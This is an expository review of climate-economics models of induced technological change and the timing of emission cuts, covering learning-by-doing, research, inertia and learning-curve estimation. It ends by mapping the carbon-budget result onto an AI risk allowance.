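In the model, cutting emissions by half costs 18 times as much as cutting them by a quarter, and eliminating them would be infinitely expensive because no clean technology can replace every use of fossil fuel. Knowledge grows by 0.5 percent a year on its own, which lowers the cost of a given amount of abatement by about 39 percent over a century.

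Induced knowledge grows with the square root of research effort, and the price of research rises in proportion to the amount done, because researchers have to come from other industries. Doubling the effort in a year therefore costs four times as much and produces only 41 percent more new knowledge. The learning-by-doing version uses the same formula with abatement in place of research.

The central run has a ceiling of 550 ppm by 2200 and a discount rate of 5 percent. Without climate policy the concentration would reach about 890 ppm by then. Goulder gives the savings from induced progress for this ceiling and for two others:

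| Ceiling in 2200 | Fall in abatement cost from induced progress |
|---|---|
| 838 ppm | 7% |
| 550 ppm | about 30% |
| 350 ppm | 51% |

The figure of 30 percent is partly an assumption. According to Schwoon and Tol, Goulder and Mathai chose the productivity of research so that abatement costs would fall by about that much in the research version. Goulder's model with Schneider, which has research but no learning, gives a fall of 10 to 15 percent. How the saving changes with the ceiling is more informative about the model. A strict ceiling requires far more abatement, so there is more for knowledge to make cheaper.

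This also explains why induced progress matters so little in the benefit-cost runs. With the damages Goulder and Mathai assumed, the best concentration in 2200 is 838 ppm, not far below what the world would reach with no policy. Research lowers abatement costs by only 2.3 percent and raises the net benefit of climate policy by 0.7 percent. In their 1998 abstract, Goulder and Mathai called the effect on total abatement in these runs generally small, but in the 2000 abstract they wrote that it can be large, especially with learning-by-doing.

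Both versions find that induced progress has little effect on the timing of abatement. The 1998 abstract calls the effect "very weak", and the 2000 abstract calls it "very slight". In 2004, Goulder said the published paths to a fixed ceiling shifted abatement towards the future by an "almost imperceptible" amount.

Schwoon and Tol describe the same simulations differently. They report that learning raised initial abatement in virtually all of them and call the increase strong. The two accounts are compatible if the increase is large only relative to the starting level. In the runs with a ceiling, the planner cuts about 0.8 percent of emissions in the first year, or some 56 million tonnes of carbon out of 7 billion. Even doubling that would hardly show on a chart where abatement eventually reaches billions of tonnes a year.

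The cost formula also suggests why research has so little effect on the early years. When abatement is small, its marginal cost is roughly proportional to the square of the amount abated. If research lowered the starting tax by a third, first-year abatement would fall by only about 18 percent, from 0.8 percent of emissions to 0.65 percent.

The rule from the two-period example helps explain why learning usually raised initial abatement in these runs. Discounting at 5 percent over two centuries already postpones most abatement, and when abatement is heavily postponed, the value of experience tends to outweigh the incentive to wait. Abatement also rises over time in all of these runs, although in theory it could have fallen with learning.

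Learning can lower costs a lot while barely changing the timing of abatement, because most of the saving comes without changing the plan. In the example with δ = 1, a planner who ignores learning and keeps to 5 and 5 still saves 12.5 percent of the total cost. Adjusting the plan to 4.7 and 5.3 raises the saving to 12.8 percent. Adjustment matters more with research, where it raises the saving from 25 to 33 percent, but in that case research halves the later cost.

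Some later readers cite the paper for the view that learning-by-doing means starting abatement early. Farrell (2015), in *Impact of market research externalities on induced technological change*, instead describes it as finding that induced progress delays abatement under both learning-by-doing and research. For learning-by-doing, the theorem supports neither reading, and the simulations support at most a small change in abatement in the first years.

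Farrell's main criticism, in a master's paper at the University of Ottawa, is that Goulder and Mathai's planner counts every benefit of new knowledge. A real firm loses some of those benefits to competitors and ignores that part when deciding how much research to do. Farrell ran a different model of the climate and the economy under ten sets of assumptions about such spillovers and related effects, and found that the contribution of induced progress to emission cuts depended on these assumptions. So even the small timing effects in Goulder and Mathai's simulations partly reflect how they modeled the market for research.

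## Numerical tests, 2002 to 2006

Goulder and Mathai's simulations used a single cost curve for all abatement. Over the next few years, modellers added learning and research to larger models, in which people choose between energy technologies, use less energy when it gets expensive, or take decades to replace old equipment. Climate targets were generally cheaper to meet when policy could speed up progress. Results differed on whether this should change emissions in the first few decades.

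### DEMETER and the case for early cuts

*Endogenous Technological Change in Climate Change Modelling*, by van der Zwaan, Gerlagh and colleagues (2002), made the clearest case for cutting emissions early. Its model of the world economy, DEMETER, has two kinds of energy, fossil and carbon-free. In 1997 carbon-free energy cost $7.20 per gigajoule, nearly three times as much as fossil energy, and supplied 4 percent of the total. At first, each doubling of the total carbon-free capacity built so far lowers the cost of carbon-free energy by 20 percent. Some buyers choose it even at the high starting price, so there is always a small market in which producers can learn.

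Van der Zwaan and colleagues ran four versions of their model that had to keep warming below 2°C, compared with 2.4°C by 2100 without climate policy. Energy demand either stayed fixed or responded to prices. The price of carbon-free energy either followed a set schedule, reaching about $3 in 2100, or depended on how much people had built.

With learning, carbon-free energy supplied more than 20 percent of the total in 2030, compared with a little over 10 percent on the fixed schedule. For the same energy use, emissions would be about a tenth lower. Later in the century, the versions with learning used less carbon-free energy than the others. The comparison changes two things at once, because with learning the price responds to use and also falls faster than on the schedule.

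Van der Zwaan and colleagues concluded that learning justifies earlier cuts than previous studies had suggested. But much of the difference from those studies comes from how energy demand is modeled. With fixed demand and prices set by a schedule rather than by learning, emissions stayed close to the no-policy path for two decades. Letting demand respond to prices lowered early emissions considerably, with or without learning. When the model included both learning and responsive demand, emissions stayed below 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year throughout the century. In the other three versions, they rose above that level and did not fall back below it until about 2050.

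The best policy in DEMETER starts with a subsidy of about 30 percent on carbon-free investment and a carbon tax close to zero. The subsidy reflects the value of experience and the tax reflects the value of avoiding carbon emissions, which are separate terms in Goulder and Mathai's condition for learning-by-doing. Learning lowers the tax, as their theorem predicts. When demand is flexible, the tax in 2100 is about $175 per tonne of carbon with learning and $380 without it.

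### Lower costs on the same path

In *Reducing CO2 Abatement Costs* (2002), Alan Manne and Richard Richels tested learning in a model called MERGE. Richels was one of the economists who had argued in 1996 for later cuts. The model divides the world into nine regions, with about a dozen ways of generating electricity. Only one of these gets cheaper with experience, along with one carbon-free fuel for other uses. That source of electricity starts at 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 4 cents for a new coal plant. Each doubling of its capacity cuts part of that cost by 20 percent, and experience does not lower the rest.

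According to Schwoon and Tol, learning in Manne and Richels's 2004 version lowered costs a great deal but had practically no effect on the best emission path. The saving was large for a ceiling of 550 ppm or higher but almost disappeared with stricter ceilings, because most of the cost then came from retiring existing energy equipment early.

A smaller model shows how learning and a late start can go together. In *Learn-by-doing and Carbon Dioxide Abatement*, Manne and Barreto (2001) limit carbon emissions from the world's electricity to 400 billion tonnes over the century, compared with 700 billion without a limit. The existing mix of power plants, mostly fossil, costs $40 per thousand kilowatt-hours. A carbon-free alternative starts at $80 and gets cheaper with use. A better alternative becomes available in 2050.

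Manne and Barreto also limited how fast a technology can grow. It can take about 1 percent of the market in its first decade and then roughly quadruple every ten years. If demand stayed level, its share could reach 5 percent after another decade, 21 percent after two and 85 percent after three.

The cheapest plan does not use the first challenger until 2020, because the budget leaves enough room to wait, even though using it in 2010 would lower the technology's cost. From 2020 to 2050 the technology grows as fast as the limit allows. The start date also depends on the challenger's initial experience. When Manne and Barreto reduced that figure to a tenth, the same drop in cost required less building, and deploying the technology earlier became worthwhile.

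Learning also makes the cheapest plan harder to find. Because the new technology gets cheaper as more of it is built, a plan that uses a lot of it and a plan that uses very little can each cost less than any similar plan. A standard computer method may stop at one of these even when the other is cheaper. Manne and Barreto used a method that searches for the best plan overall, which was practical only for small models. They also pointed out that two very different plans may cost almost the same. A precise start date from such a model can therefore depend on a small difference in cost.

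### Research that displaces other research

Most models of the whole economy at this time included research instead of learning-by-doing. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who created DICE, built a research version called R&DICE, which he presented in 1999 and published in 2002. In DICE, a higher price for carbon energy leads people to replace it with capital and labour, for instance by buying more efficient equipment, whereas in R&DICE it leads firms to invent less carbon-intensive products and processes. According to van der Zwaan and colleagues, Nordhaus concluded that this induced innovation was likely to matter less than the substitution in DICE.

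The gains from research may also be smaller than they appear if it draws researchers away from other work. David Popp's ENTICE model (2004), which adds energy research to DICE, accounts for this displacement, as Goulder and Schneider's earlier model did.

The size of the loss depends on how much other research is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that every dollar of research brings society $4 in benefits, because other firms use the results too. If an extra dollar of energy research displaces no other research, the net gain is $3. If half of it comes out of other research, society gains $4 from the energy research, loses $2 from the other research, and spends 50 cents more on research in total, for a net gain of $1.50. If all of it comes out of other research, the net gain is zero.

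Displacement weakens the case for delaying abatement because it makes research cost society more, so less research is done and later abatement costs fall less. Schwoon and Tol varied the productivity of research in Goulder and Mathai's model rather than displacement, but the two work in a similar way. The concentration ceiling is 550 ppm and the discount rate is 5 percent.

| Productivity of research | Saving in total cost | Fall in starting carbon tax | Approximate fall in first-year abatement |
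|---|---|---|---|
| Half the central value | 11% | 13% | 7% |
| Central value | 23% | 26% | 14% |
| Twice the central value | 40% | 45% | 25% |

The last column follows from the fall in the tax and the cost formula in Goulder and Mathai's simulations.

The same knowledge may serve both climate and other purposes, although the displacement assumption treats the two kinds of research as rivals. In *Learning by Doing vs Learning by Researching in a Model of Climate Change Policy Analysis* (2003), Galeotti, Castelnuovo and colleagues used a single stock of knowledge that raises output and also changes emissions per unit of output. People build up the stock through research in one version of the model and through experience in the other. Knowledge that makes production cleaner but also larger can raise or lower total emissions, so a fall in emissions per unit of output is not enough to determine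 how much abatement to do early. Galeotti and colleagues offered their simulations as an illustration of the two mechanisms.

### What inertia does to the learning effect

Löschel surveyed these models in *Technological Change in Economic Models of Environmental Policy* and found that induced progress tends to bring abatement forward. But he criticised models with many separate energy technologies for letting a new one spread almost as soon as it becomes cheaper. These models leave out inertia in the energy system and the cost of switching, so they underestimate what abatement costs.

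Schwoon and Tol tested the effect of inertia by adding Ha-Duong and colleagues' cost of changing course to Goulder and Mathai's model. They set the characteristic time of the energy system at 30 years, towards the low end of the 20 to 50 years in Ha-Duong and colleagues' study. They also lowered the ordinary cost of abatement to keep the total cost of the plan without induced progress unchanged. The cost of changing course then made up about a third of discounted costs over the first century.

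Greater inertia raised early abatement. When the characteristic time was 50 years rather than 20, abatement in the cheapest plan was about 0.3 billion tonnes of carbon a year higher at first and about 0.5 billion tonnes lower around 2075. Schwoon and Tol acknowledge that part of the early increase is an artefact, because the planner in the model can choose the starting level without paying to reach it.

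Inertia also halved the amount by which research lowered initial abatement. Without inertia, learning raised abatement until about 2030 and lowered it after that. With inertia, learning made practically no difference to abatement until about 2025 and lowered it slightly from then on.

In runs with inertia, learning lowered abatement from the start if Schwoon and Tol cut the discount rate from 5 to 2.5 percent, doubled the productivity of learning, or removed outside progress. With a ceiling of 450 ppm, it did so in every variant they tried.

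The two-period example above can reproduce the reversal. With a discount factor of 0.25 and no learning, the planner abates 2 units early and 8 late. Learning raises early abatement to 2.1. If changing course also adds a cost of (A₂ − A₁)² in the second period, the planner without learning abates 3.85 units early and 6.15 late. Late abatement is now less than twice early abatement, so by the rule derived earlier, learning should lower early abatement. It does, but only slightly, to 3.83.

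In this example, inertia nearly doubles early abatement, while learning changes it by less than 1 percent. Schwoon and Tol likewise explain their results by the high early abatement that inertia already requires. They also stress diminishing returns to experience, which the example leaves out.

In their simulations, research lowered total costs by 22.5 percent without inertia and 20.2 percent with it. Learning-by-doing lowered them by 35 and 32 percent, respectively. As in the two-period example, most of the saving did not depend on changing the schedule.

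The model assumes that knowledge lowers the cost of abatement but not the cost of changing the level of abatement quickly. If firms that have installed clean equipment also become better at expanding, early experience would be worth more than it is in the model. Schwoon and Tol also note that there is little evidence for the parameters that describe induced progress.

### Why the models disagree

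In 2006 the Innovation Modeling Comparison Project compared ten models under the same ceilings on carbon dioxide. Induced progress lowered the cost of abatement in every model, but by much more in some than in others. The carbon price rose throughout the century in some models and fell towards the end in others. The organisers traced much of the spread to differences in baseline emissions, in investors' foresight and options, and in the carbon-free technologies each model included. These differences made it hard to isolate the effect of learning or research, and Coppens and colleagues later compared the mechanisms within one simple model.

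DEMETER and MERGE both use a learning rate of 20 percent, but DEMETER applies it at first to the full price of carbon-free energy, while MERGE applies it only to the part above a fixed minimum. The table gives the starting costs and the lowest costs that learning can reach.

| Model | Starting cost | Lowest cost | Fossil or existing alternative | Saving from the first doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
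| DEMETER | $7.20 per gigajoule | $1.13 | $2.50, falling to $2.25 | 20% |
| MERGE, low-cost case | 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour | 3.5 | 4.1 | 13% |
| MERGE, high-cost case | 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour | 5.5 | 4.1 | 8% |
| Manne and Barreto, first challenger | 8.0 cents per kilowatt-hour | 3.0 | 4.0 | 8% |

The MERGE figures leave out a general cost decline of 0.5 percent a year, which applies to most technologies in the model. Carbon-free energy in DEMETER can eventually fall to half the price of fossil energy, and building it early makes this happen sooner, whereas in the high-cost case of MERGE, learning alone never makes carbon-free electricity as cheap as coal. An early unit of clean energy is therefore a much better investment in DEMETER than in MERGE.

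The number of technologies matters because not every way of cutting emissions produces useful experience. In DEMETER, people can avoid emissions only by using less energy or by building carbon-free energy, and building carbon-free energy always adds to learning. MERGE also has efficient gas plants, available from 2010, that generate a kilowatt-hour for about 3 cents and with about half the carbon emissions of a new coal plant. A planner can start cutting emissions with those plants and gain no experience with the technology whose costs fall through learning. Schwoon and Tol mention a model by Rasmussen (2001) in which learning reduces only the cost of renewable energy, and including learning in that model slightly lowered near-term abatement.

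Limits on expansion can also hide the effect of learning. In MERGE, Manne and Richels limit how quickly new technologies can be introduced and old ones retired. If a technology is already growing as fast as the limit allows, making it more valuable can't speed it up. DEMETER relies on small early markets instead of a fixed limit on growth. But growth limits can also favour an early start, because a technology that needs three decades to take over the market has to begin well before the budget runs out.

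These models all use a discount rate of about 5 percent, so discounting does not explain why they disagree, but it does affect the result within a model. Learning-by-doing means paying more now to pay less later, and Manne and Barreto describe it as an investment that depends critically on the discount rate. A low rate makes that investment more attractive, but it also raises early abatement in the plan without learning. In Schwoon and Tol's runs with inertia, this second effect was strong enough that a lower rate turned the learning effect negative.

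Displacement of research does not explain why the results of DEMETER and MERGE differ either, since both models rely on learning-by-doing. It mainly explains why the savings vary so much among models based on research.

Inertia, by contrast, changed the result within DEMETER. Gerlagh (2005), in *The Value of ITC under Climate Stabilization*, added carbon capture and storage to the model and ran it with ceilings from 550 down to 400 ppm. The model still had learning-by-doing, but the timing of emission cuts now depended relatively little on whether technology responded to policy. It depended more on the age structure of the world's equipment, which governs how fast cleaner plants can replace old ones.

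## Policy instruments, cost functions and measured learning, 2005 to 2025

Goulder and Mathai's planner can pay for as much research as the plan requires. A real government may find this difficult, because private firms do much of the research on clean energy and most national accounts do not list it separately, so officials have trouble targeting it with a subsidy. In *Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy* (2007; journal version 2009), Gerlagh, Kverndokk and Rosendahl proved that if the government has only a carbon tax, a research model can behave exactly like a learning-by-doing model.

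### Research that only a market can fund

In their research model, firms cut emissions with specialised equipment, and technology improves as inventors add new kinds of it. A patent lasts one period, which is ten years in the simulations, and afterwards anyone may use the idea. An inventor therefore earns money only if firms buy the equipment within those ten years. Total research spending comes to

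R = (1 − β)βγ × τA,

where τ is the carbon tax and A is abatement, so that τA is the value of the market for abatement. The constants β and γ describe how equipment contributes to abatement. With the values in the simulations, research spending is about 11 percent of the market.

If nobody abates, there is no market and nobody does research. A government with only a carbon tax can therefore increase research only by making firms abate more now, which enlarges the market. In the two-period example above, the later cost g would then depend on early abatement A₁, as it does under learning-by-doing.

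A government with more instruments can separate the two. The model has three market failures: firms ignore the harm from their emissions, patent holders charge too much for equipment, and researchers ignore their effects on other researchers. Those effects can be good, when ideas spread, or bad, when researchers compete for the same discoveries. The government can correct all three failures with a carbon tax, an equipment subsidy, and a subsidy or tax on research. The carbon tax then equals θ, the harm done by one more tonne of emissions.

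Without the other two instruments, the best carbon tax is higher:

research: τ/θ = 1 + [ψ/(α + βγ)] × ηH/(θA)

learning-by-doing: τ/θ = 1 + ψ × ηH/(θA)

Here ηH is the value of the whole stock of knowledge, θA is the value of current abatement, and α and ψ are constants. The two formulas have the same form. In both, the tax exceeds the harm by the most when the industry is young, because knowledge is then worth a lot compared with the small amount of current abatement. The gap shrinks as the industry matures.

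The two models give identical paths only if they have the same long-run equilibrium and match in three other respects. In the simulations, spending 1 percent more on abatement produces about 0.9 percent more abatement while earlier knowledge stays fixed, and about 1.2 percent more once knowledge has fully adjusted. About 86 percent of the value of knowledge carries over from one period to the next, before discounting. When the paths are identical, an observer who saw only carbon taxes and emissions could not tell which model had produced them.

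The argument depends on patents being short-lived. An inventor whose patent expires in 2020 earns nothing from a technology that becomes useful in 2040, so a general research subsidy favours inventions that pay back quickly and still leaves little reason to work on those that will become useful much later. If inventors always received a fixed share of the value of their inventions, such as half, a constant subsidy for all research would make up the difference.

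Gerlagh and colleagues simulated the move from fossil to carbon-free energy at a discount rate of 5 percent. With only a carbon tax, the best tax started at about twice the harm from a tonne of emissions. A planner with all three instruments, held to the same total discounted climate damage, brought research forward and used slightly less carbon-free energy at first, catching up around 2040. The difference was small compared with the effect of having a climate policy at all.

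The proof compares the carbon tax with the harm from emissions, and assumes that the government cannot direct any research. It does not show that research calls for more early abatement than would be needed without progress. Gerlagh and colleagues agree that if a government can direct research, much of the early effort should go into research. Many governments do pay for energy research, so the real situation lies between these two cases. The timing of abatement therefore depends on who can pay for research, as well as on whether progress comes from research or use.

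### Learning that scales costs and learning that subtracts from them

The timing also depends on how experience lowers costs. Seshadri writes the average cost of abatement as

(cost without learning − f(M)) × h(M),

where M is all the abatement done so far. If learning is multiplicative, f is zero and h falls as experience grows. A 20 percent reduction then takes $2 off a $10 tonne and $100 off a $500 tonne. If learning is additive, h stays at 1 and f grows, so that experience takes the same number of dollars off every tonne.

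Compared with a plan that has no learning and the same fixed emissions budget, additive learning moves abatement earlier if the interest rate is positive, while multiplicative learning moves it later at any interest rate.

In the additive case, each tonne avoided takes a fixed amount off the cost of every later tonne. The total saving is therefore proportional to the number of pairs consisting of an earlier and a later tonne. Total abatement is fixed, so the number of pairs is fixed too, and at a zero interest rate the schedule does not affect the total saving. At a positive interest rate, the same savings are worth more if they come sooner, which favours earlier abatement.

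The two-period example gives the same answer. Let the late cost be ½A₂² − 0.2A₁A₂, so that each early unit takes 0.2 off the cost of each late unit. The condition for the cheapest plan becomes

A₁ = δA₂ + 0.2δ(A₂ − A₁).

The last term raises early abatement whenever the plan without learning has more abatement late than early. Early abatement rises from 2.0 to 2.2 when δ = 0.25 and stays at 5.0 when δ = 1.

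Multiplicative learning saves most on expensive tonnes, so the planner has a reason to delay abating them until experience has accumulated. In the two-period example, such learning could still raise early abatement if late abatement was more than twice early abatement. Seshadri's result has no such exception because people in his model learn continuously.

Moving one tonne of abatement from a given day to the day before raises the total cost. The planner is ahead on experience for only a day, since cumulative abatement is the same afterwards, and abatement on the two days is almost equal, so the later amount is never twice the earlier one. Moving a tonne across several decades amounts to a series of such moves, each of which raises the cost. The two-period example exaggerates the value of early experience because people in it learn nothing from late abatement while they are doing it.

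Learning was also continuous in Goulder and Mathai's simulations, but it usually raised initial abatement, probably because knowledge in those runs grows with the square root of each year's abatement. An extra tonne of abatement adds much more knowledge in a year with little abatement than in a year with a lot, so spreading abatement into the early years increases total knowledge. In Seshadri's model, each tonne abated adds the same amount of experience whatever the year.

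Seshadri notes that empirical studies point to multiplicative learning, as in the usual learning curve. Additive learning at a constant rate cannot continue indefinitely, because costs would become negative. In his simulations, at 3 percent interest, the carbon tax with multiplicative learning is below the no-learning tax throughout. With additive learning, the tax starts above the no-learning tax and falls below it only much later.

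### What current climate models assume

Coppens and colleagues surveyed the large models that inform climate policy. They began with 87 and kept those that cover the whole world, estimate the cost of cutting emissions from energy, and had appeared in recent work and in more than one project. After they combined versions of the same model, 22 families remained.

Progress is exogenous in 13 of the 22 models. Five more are what Coppens and colleagues call semi-endogenous, meaning that a technology gets cheaper as people use it but the carbon price does not reflect this. Only the other four count the value of future learning when setting policy, and most applications of one of those turn this feature off. Two of the 22 represent research spending explicitly. Messner added learning curves to MESSAGE in the 1990s, but its main version is one of the 13 exogenous models.

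To measure the effect of these assumptions, Coppens and colleagues fitted a simple model to 739 scenarios from 13 model families. If they attributed the fall in costs to time, the cost of a given amount of abatement fell by about 3 percent a year, and eventually by about 85 percent. If they attributed it to use, costs fell by 14 percent with each doubling of total abatement. They then calculated the best policy for a planner who weighs abatement costs against climate damage.

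| Source of progress | Marginal abatement cost, 2020 | Marginal abatement cost, 2050 | Emissions in 2030, billion tonnes | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $191 | $421 | 39.1 | 3.0°C |
| Passage of time | $140 | $285 | 40.9 | 2.5°C |
| Learning-by-doing | $213 | $346 | 30.5 | 2.4°C |

Outside progress raises emissions slightly in 2030 because the planner waits for lower costs. Learning reduces that year's emissions by more than a fifth compared with no progress. The planner will pay $213 to avoid the last tonne in 2020, of which $143 is for the avoided climate damage and $70 is for the experience gained.

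The result changes when the planner must instead keep warming below 1.75°C at the lowest cost. Short-run emissions are then higher with learning than with no progress, but lower than with outside progress. Compared with no progress, the marginal cost in 2020 is 33 percent lower with learning and 26 percent lower with outside progress. Experience still accounts for $98 of the $242 marginal cost under learning.

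The two kinds of analysis differ because a planner who weighs costs against damage wants more total abatement when it becomes cheaper, so abatement can increase both now and later. With a fixed budget, each extra tonne abated early replaces one abated later. Coppens and colleagues add that when a target requires very fast cuts, the incentive to wait for lower costs outweighs the value of experience. A low discount rate has a similar effect in their cost-benefit runs, where learning then lowers the starting marginal cost from $384 to $344.

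In another cost-benefit run, they kept the fall in costs from learning but had the planner treat it as automatic. Compared with that run, counting the value of experience raised the starting marginal cost by 41 percent and lowered 2050 emissions by 10 percent. Eighteen of the 22 model families leave this incentive out. Both percentages are upper bounds on the resulting error, because some real-world progress would happen anyway.

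Research leads to a different kind of early action than learning-by-doing does. Coppens and colleagues show that if research spending is small relative to the economy, the best path for emissions is the same as if costs had fallen at the same rate on their own. This result agrees with Goulder and Mathai's, and both assume that the government can pay for research. When knowledge comes from both research and use, the best subsidy for each is proportional to how much knowledge one more unit of it produces. Early use can be valuable even if progress is impossible without research, because using a technology may make research on it more productive.

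Research models also differ in whether discoveries become easier or harder to make. Acemoglu and colleagues (2012) found that a temporary subsidy for clean research could allow carbon taxes to stay very low. In their model, productivity grows in proportion to the level already reached, so each advance makes the next one easier. Coppens and colleagues point out that such a model cannot reproduce the learning curves measured for real technologies, which imply that each advance makes the next one harder.

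Some outside progress favours earlier cuts. For example, the economy might become less carbon-intensive on its own, lowering baseline emissions from 40 to 36 billion tonnes. In Coppens and colleagues' cost formula, the marginal cost of holding emissions at 30 billion tonnes then drops by about 26 percent, because there is less to abate. The marginal cost of holding them at 10 billion rises by about 7 percent, because each tonne cut is a larger share of the lower baseline. Under a fixed budget, it is then cheaper to cut more at the start and less towards the end.

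Uncertainty about progress is another argument for cutting emissions earlier. Abatement costs rise faster than the amount abated, so a planner who counts on rapid progress and does not get it will find it very expensive to catch up. Coppens and colleagues conjecture that this effect is largest when the budget is fixed and progress does not depend on abatement. They know of no study that finds the best path when information about progress arrives gradually.

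### Equipment that takes decades to build

Inertia also favours an early start, as Ha-Duong and colleagues and Schwoon and Tol found. Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017), in *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, modelled the slow build-up of clean equipment without learning. In their model, people choose how much clean equipment to build rather than setting each year's abatement directly, and the equipment avoids emissions until it wears out. Building faster costs more per unit because skilled workers and factories are scarce.

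Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year and has a budget of 800 billion. If it starts now, it can cut emissions in a straight line to zero over 40 years by building enough equipment each year to avoid another billion tonnes annually. If it waits ten years, it will have used half the budget and have only 20 years to finish, so it must build twice as fast. If cost rises with the square of the building rate, each of those years costs four times as much. Even at a discount rate of 5 percent, waiting raises the programme's total discounted cost by about 77 percent.

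Vogt-Schilb and colleagues express the best rate of building as

(r + d)c′(x) − dc′(x)/dt = λe^(rt).

Here x is the equipment built in a year, c′(x) is the price of one more unit, dc′(x)/dt is the rate at which that price changes, and d is the rate at which equipment wears out. The left side is the cost of renting a unit, which is interest plus wear minus any rise in resale value. The right side is the carbon price, which follows the Hotelling rule. A buyer thus pays for emissions avoided in future years, when carbon will be more expensive.

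For example, if the carbon price is $20 now and rises at the interest rate of 5 percent, equipment that avoids one tonne a year for 30 years is worth 30 × $20 = $600, as long as the sector still has emissions left to avoid. Dividing $600 by the discounted number of tonnes gives about $39 a tonne. Someone who compared that with the current carbon price of $20 would wrongly reject the investment.

Vogt-Schilb and colleagues compared their model with one that uses an ordinary cost curve, under the same carbon budget and with the same cost data. With the cost curve, the planner spends $100 billion in the first year and immediately cuts emissions by 12 billion tonnes, about 40 percent of the world total. In their model, where equipment takes time to build, the planner spends $300 billion in the first year and cuts less than one billion tonnes. Acting early in this model means spending early on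 equipment that mostly reduces emissions in later years.

Their model also changes which cuts should come first. Industry is more expensive to clean up than buildings and has more emissions to avoid, so cuts there need to start sooner. In their simulation, it can be worth paying $25 a tonne in industry before using a $15 option in buildings. In a summary for VoxEU, they stress that the result holds even when no technical change is expected. A bus or rail network, for example, may take decades to finish even if engineers learn little new from building it.

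### Telling use apart from time

If use and the passage of time affect the best schedule differently, a planner needs to know how much each contributes to falling costs. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that the usual measurements cannot show this. Total output and the progress that would have occurred anyway both grow over time. A statistician who relates cost only to total output therefore credits learning with the effects of both, and generally overestimates the learning rate.

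Suppose a technology's total output grows by 20 percent a year while its cost falls by 7 percent a year. Three points of that come from outside progress and four from learning. The true learning exponent is 4/20 = 0.20, a learning rate of 13 percent per doubling. A statistician who leaves out the time trend gets 7/20 = 0.35, or 22 percent. Both formulas fit the past equally well, as does one that attributes everything to time. They differ only when growth changes:

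| Assumed cause of the fall in cost | Learning rate | Annual fall while total output grows 20% a year | Annual fall if growth slows to 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 22% | 7% | 1.75% |
| Learning and time | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| Time only | 0% | 7% | 7% |

A government that doubles total output ahead of schedule would expect a 22 percent saving and get 13 percent. Causation can also run the other way, since people buy more of a technology when it gets cheaper. In two empirical tests, Nordhaus found that estimates of learning changed with the form of the equation. A model that minimises cost makes the problem worse, because it tends to select the technologies with the highest learning rates, including those whose rates have been overestimated.

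Coppens and colleagues met the same difficulty in their scenarios. Time and total abatement rose together so closely that they could not estimate both effects at once, and had to attribute all the progress to one or the other. (Anyone who asks whether research or use has made AI systems safer faces a similar problem.)

Better evidence requires cases where output grew for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used American military production in the Second World War, when the needs of the war largely determined demand. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a time trend. This supports Nordhaus's warning, but it also shows that the learning effect is partly real. It is uncertain how closely wartime factories resemble solar or battery plants.

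### Why solar panels became cheaper

Another approach is to estimate how much each cause contributed to a fall in a product's cost. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) did this for solar modules in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules*. They wrote the cost of a module as a function of quantities such as its efficiency, the materials it uses and the size of the factory, and calculated how much each contributed to the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Higher efficiency contributed the most, almost a quarter of the fall.

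They then traced these changes to research, economies of scale and learning-by-doing. Public and private research together contributed the most over the whole period, though economies of scale became nearly as important after 2001. Learning-by-doing, in the narrow sense of improvement through repeated production, contributed less.

Kavlak and colleagues concluded that policies to expand the market played a key role in making solar power cheaper, because the market led firms to pay for research and build larger factories. Gerlagh and colleagues model the same mechanism. In a learning curve, the whole fall in cost counts as an effect of use, although much of the work behind it took place in laboratories.

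The distinction matters for timing because delay affects each cause differently. A government could in principle fund more of the research directly and install fewer panels early. Economies of scale depend on current factory size, so a country that starts late can get some of them by building large factories at once. Only experience from production requires someone to have built the earlier panels.

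Learning curves can still help with forecasting while the conditions behind them last. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, Way and colleagues (2022) used them and found that a fast move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. They argued that the large climate models had repeatedly overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated its growth.

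Coppens and colleagues cite that paper for learning rates of 32 percent for solar power, 19 percent for wind, 42 percent for batteries, and zero for nuclear and hydroelectric power. The first three are probably learning exponents rather than learning rates. An exponent of 0.32 means that cost falls by about 20 percent per doubling, which is the usual estimate for solar. The exponents for wind and batteries would mean falls of about 12 and 25 percent. On either reading, technologies differ so much that the average rate of 14 percent in the climate scenarios is a poor guide to any one of them.

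Nordhaus's objection applies to these forecasts too. If some of the past fall in solar costs came from progress unrelated to deployment, a fast transition would lower costs by less than the learning curve predicts, and a slow transition would still benefit from some of that progress.

In Coppens and colleagues' cost-benefit runs, the starting marginal cost depends more on the source of progress than on its speed. Varying the speed of learning within the statistical uncertainty of their estimates moves that cost only between $210 and $215, while attributing the progress to time instead of learning lowers it from $213 to $140.

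## Applying the climate result to an AI risk allowance

The source of progress matters even more for an AI risk allowance than in the climate models, because developers can learn about safety from the same activity that uses up the allowance.

No published work appears to apply Goulder and Mathai's result to AI risk. The closest is *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, part of an online framework for limiting the risk of delegating tasks to AI systems. It uses climate policy's methods for dividing, trading and auditing a budget, but not the economics of when to spend it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats safety knowledge as a stock that lowers all later hazard and draws on environmental economists' models of catastrophe, but does not discuss the climate models of learning and abatement. The calculations below are original to this report unless a source is cited.

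### From emissions to hazard

| Climate | AI |
|---|---|
| Emissions | Hazard incurred |
| Carbon budget | Risk allowance |
| Abatement | Hazard avoided, through safety measures or by holding systems back |
| Clean technology | Safety knowledge |
| Clean-energy research | Safety research |
| Building and running clean technology | Practising restraint and safety measures |
| Burning fossil fuel | Operating risky systems |

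The analogy is weakest between clean technology and safety knowledge. A solar panel replaces a coal plant, whereas safety knowledge usually makes the risky system itself less dangerous, much as a more efficient engine lets a car burn less fuel per kilometre. Developers may run more systems when those systems are safer, just as people may drive further in efficient cars. How many more they run determines whether research is a reason to spend the allowance early or late.

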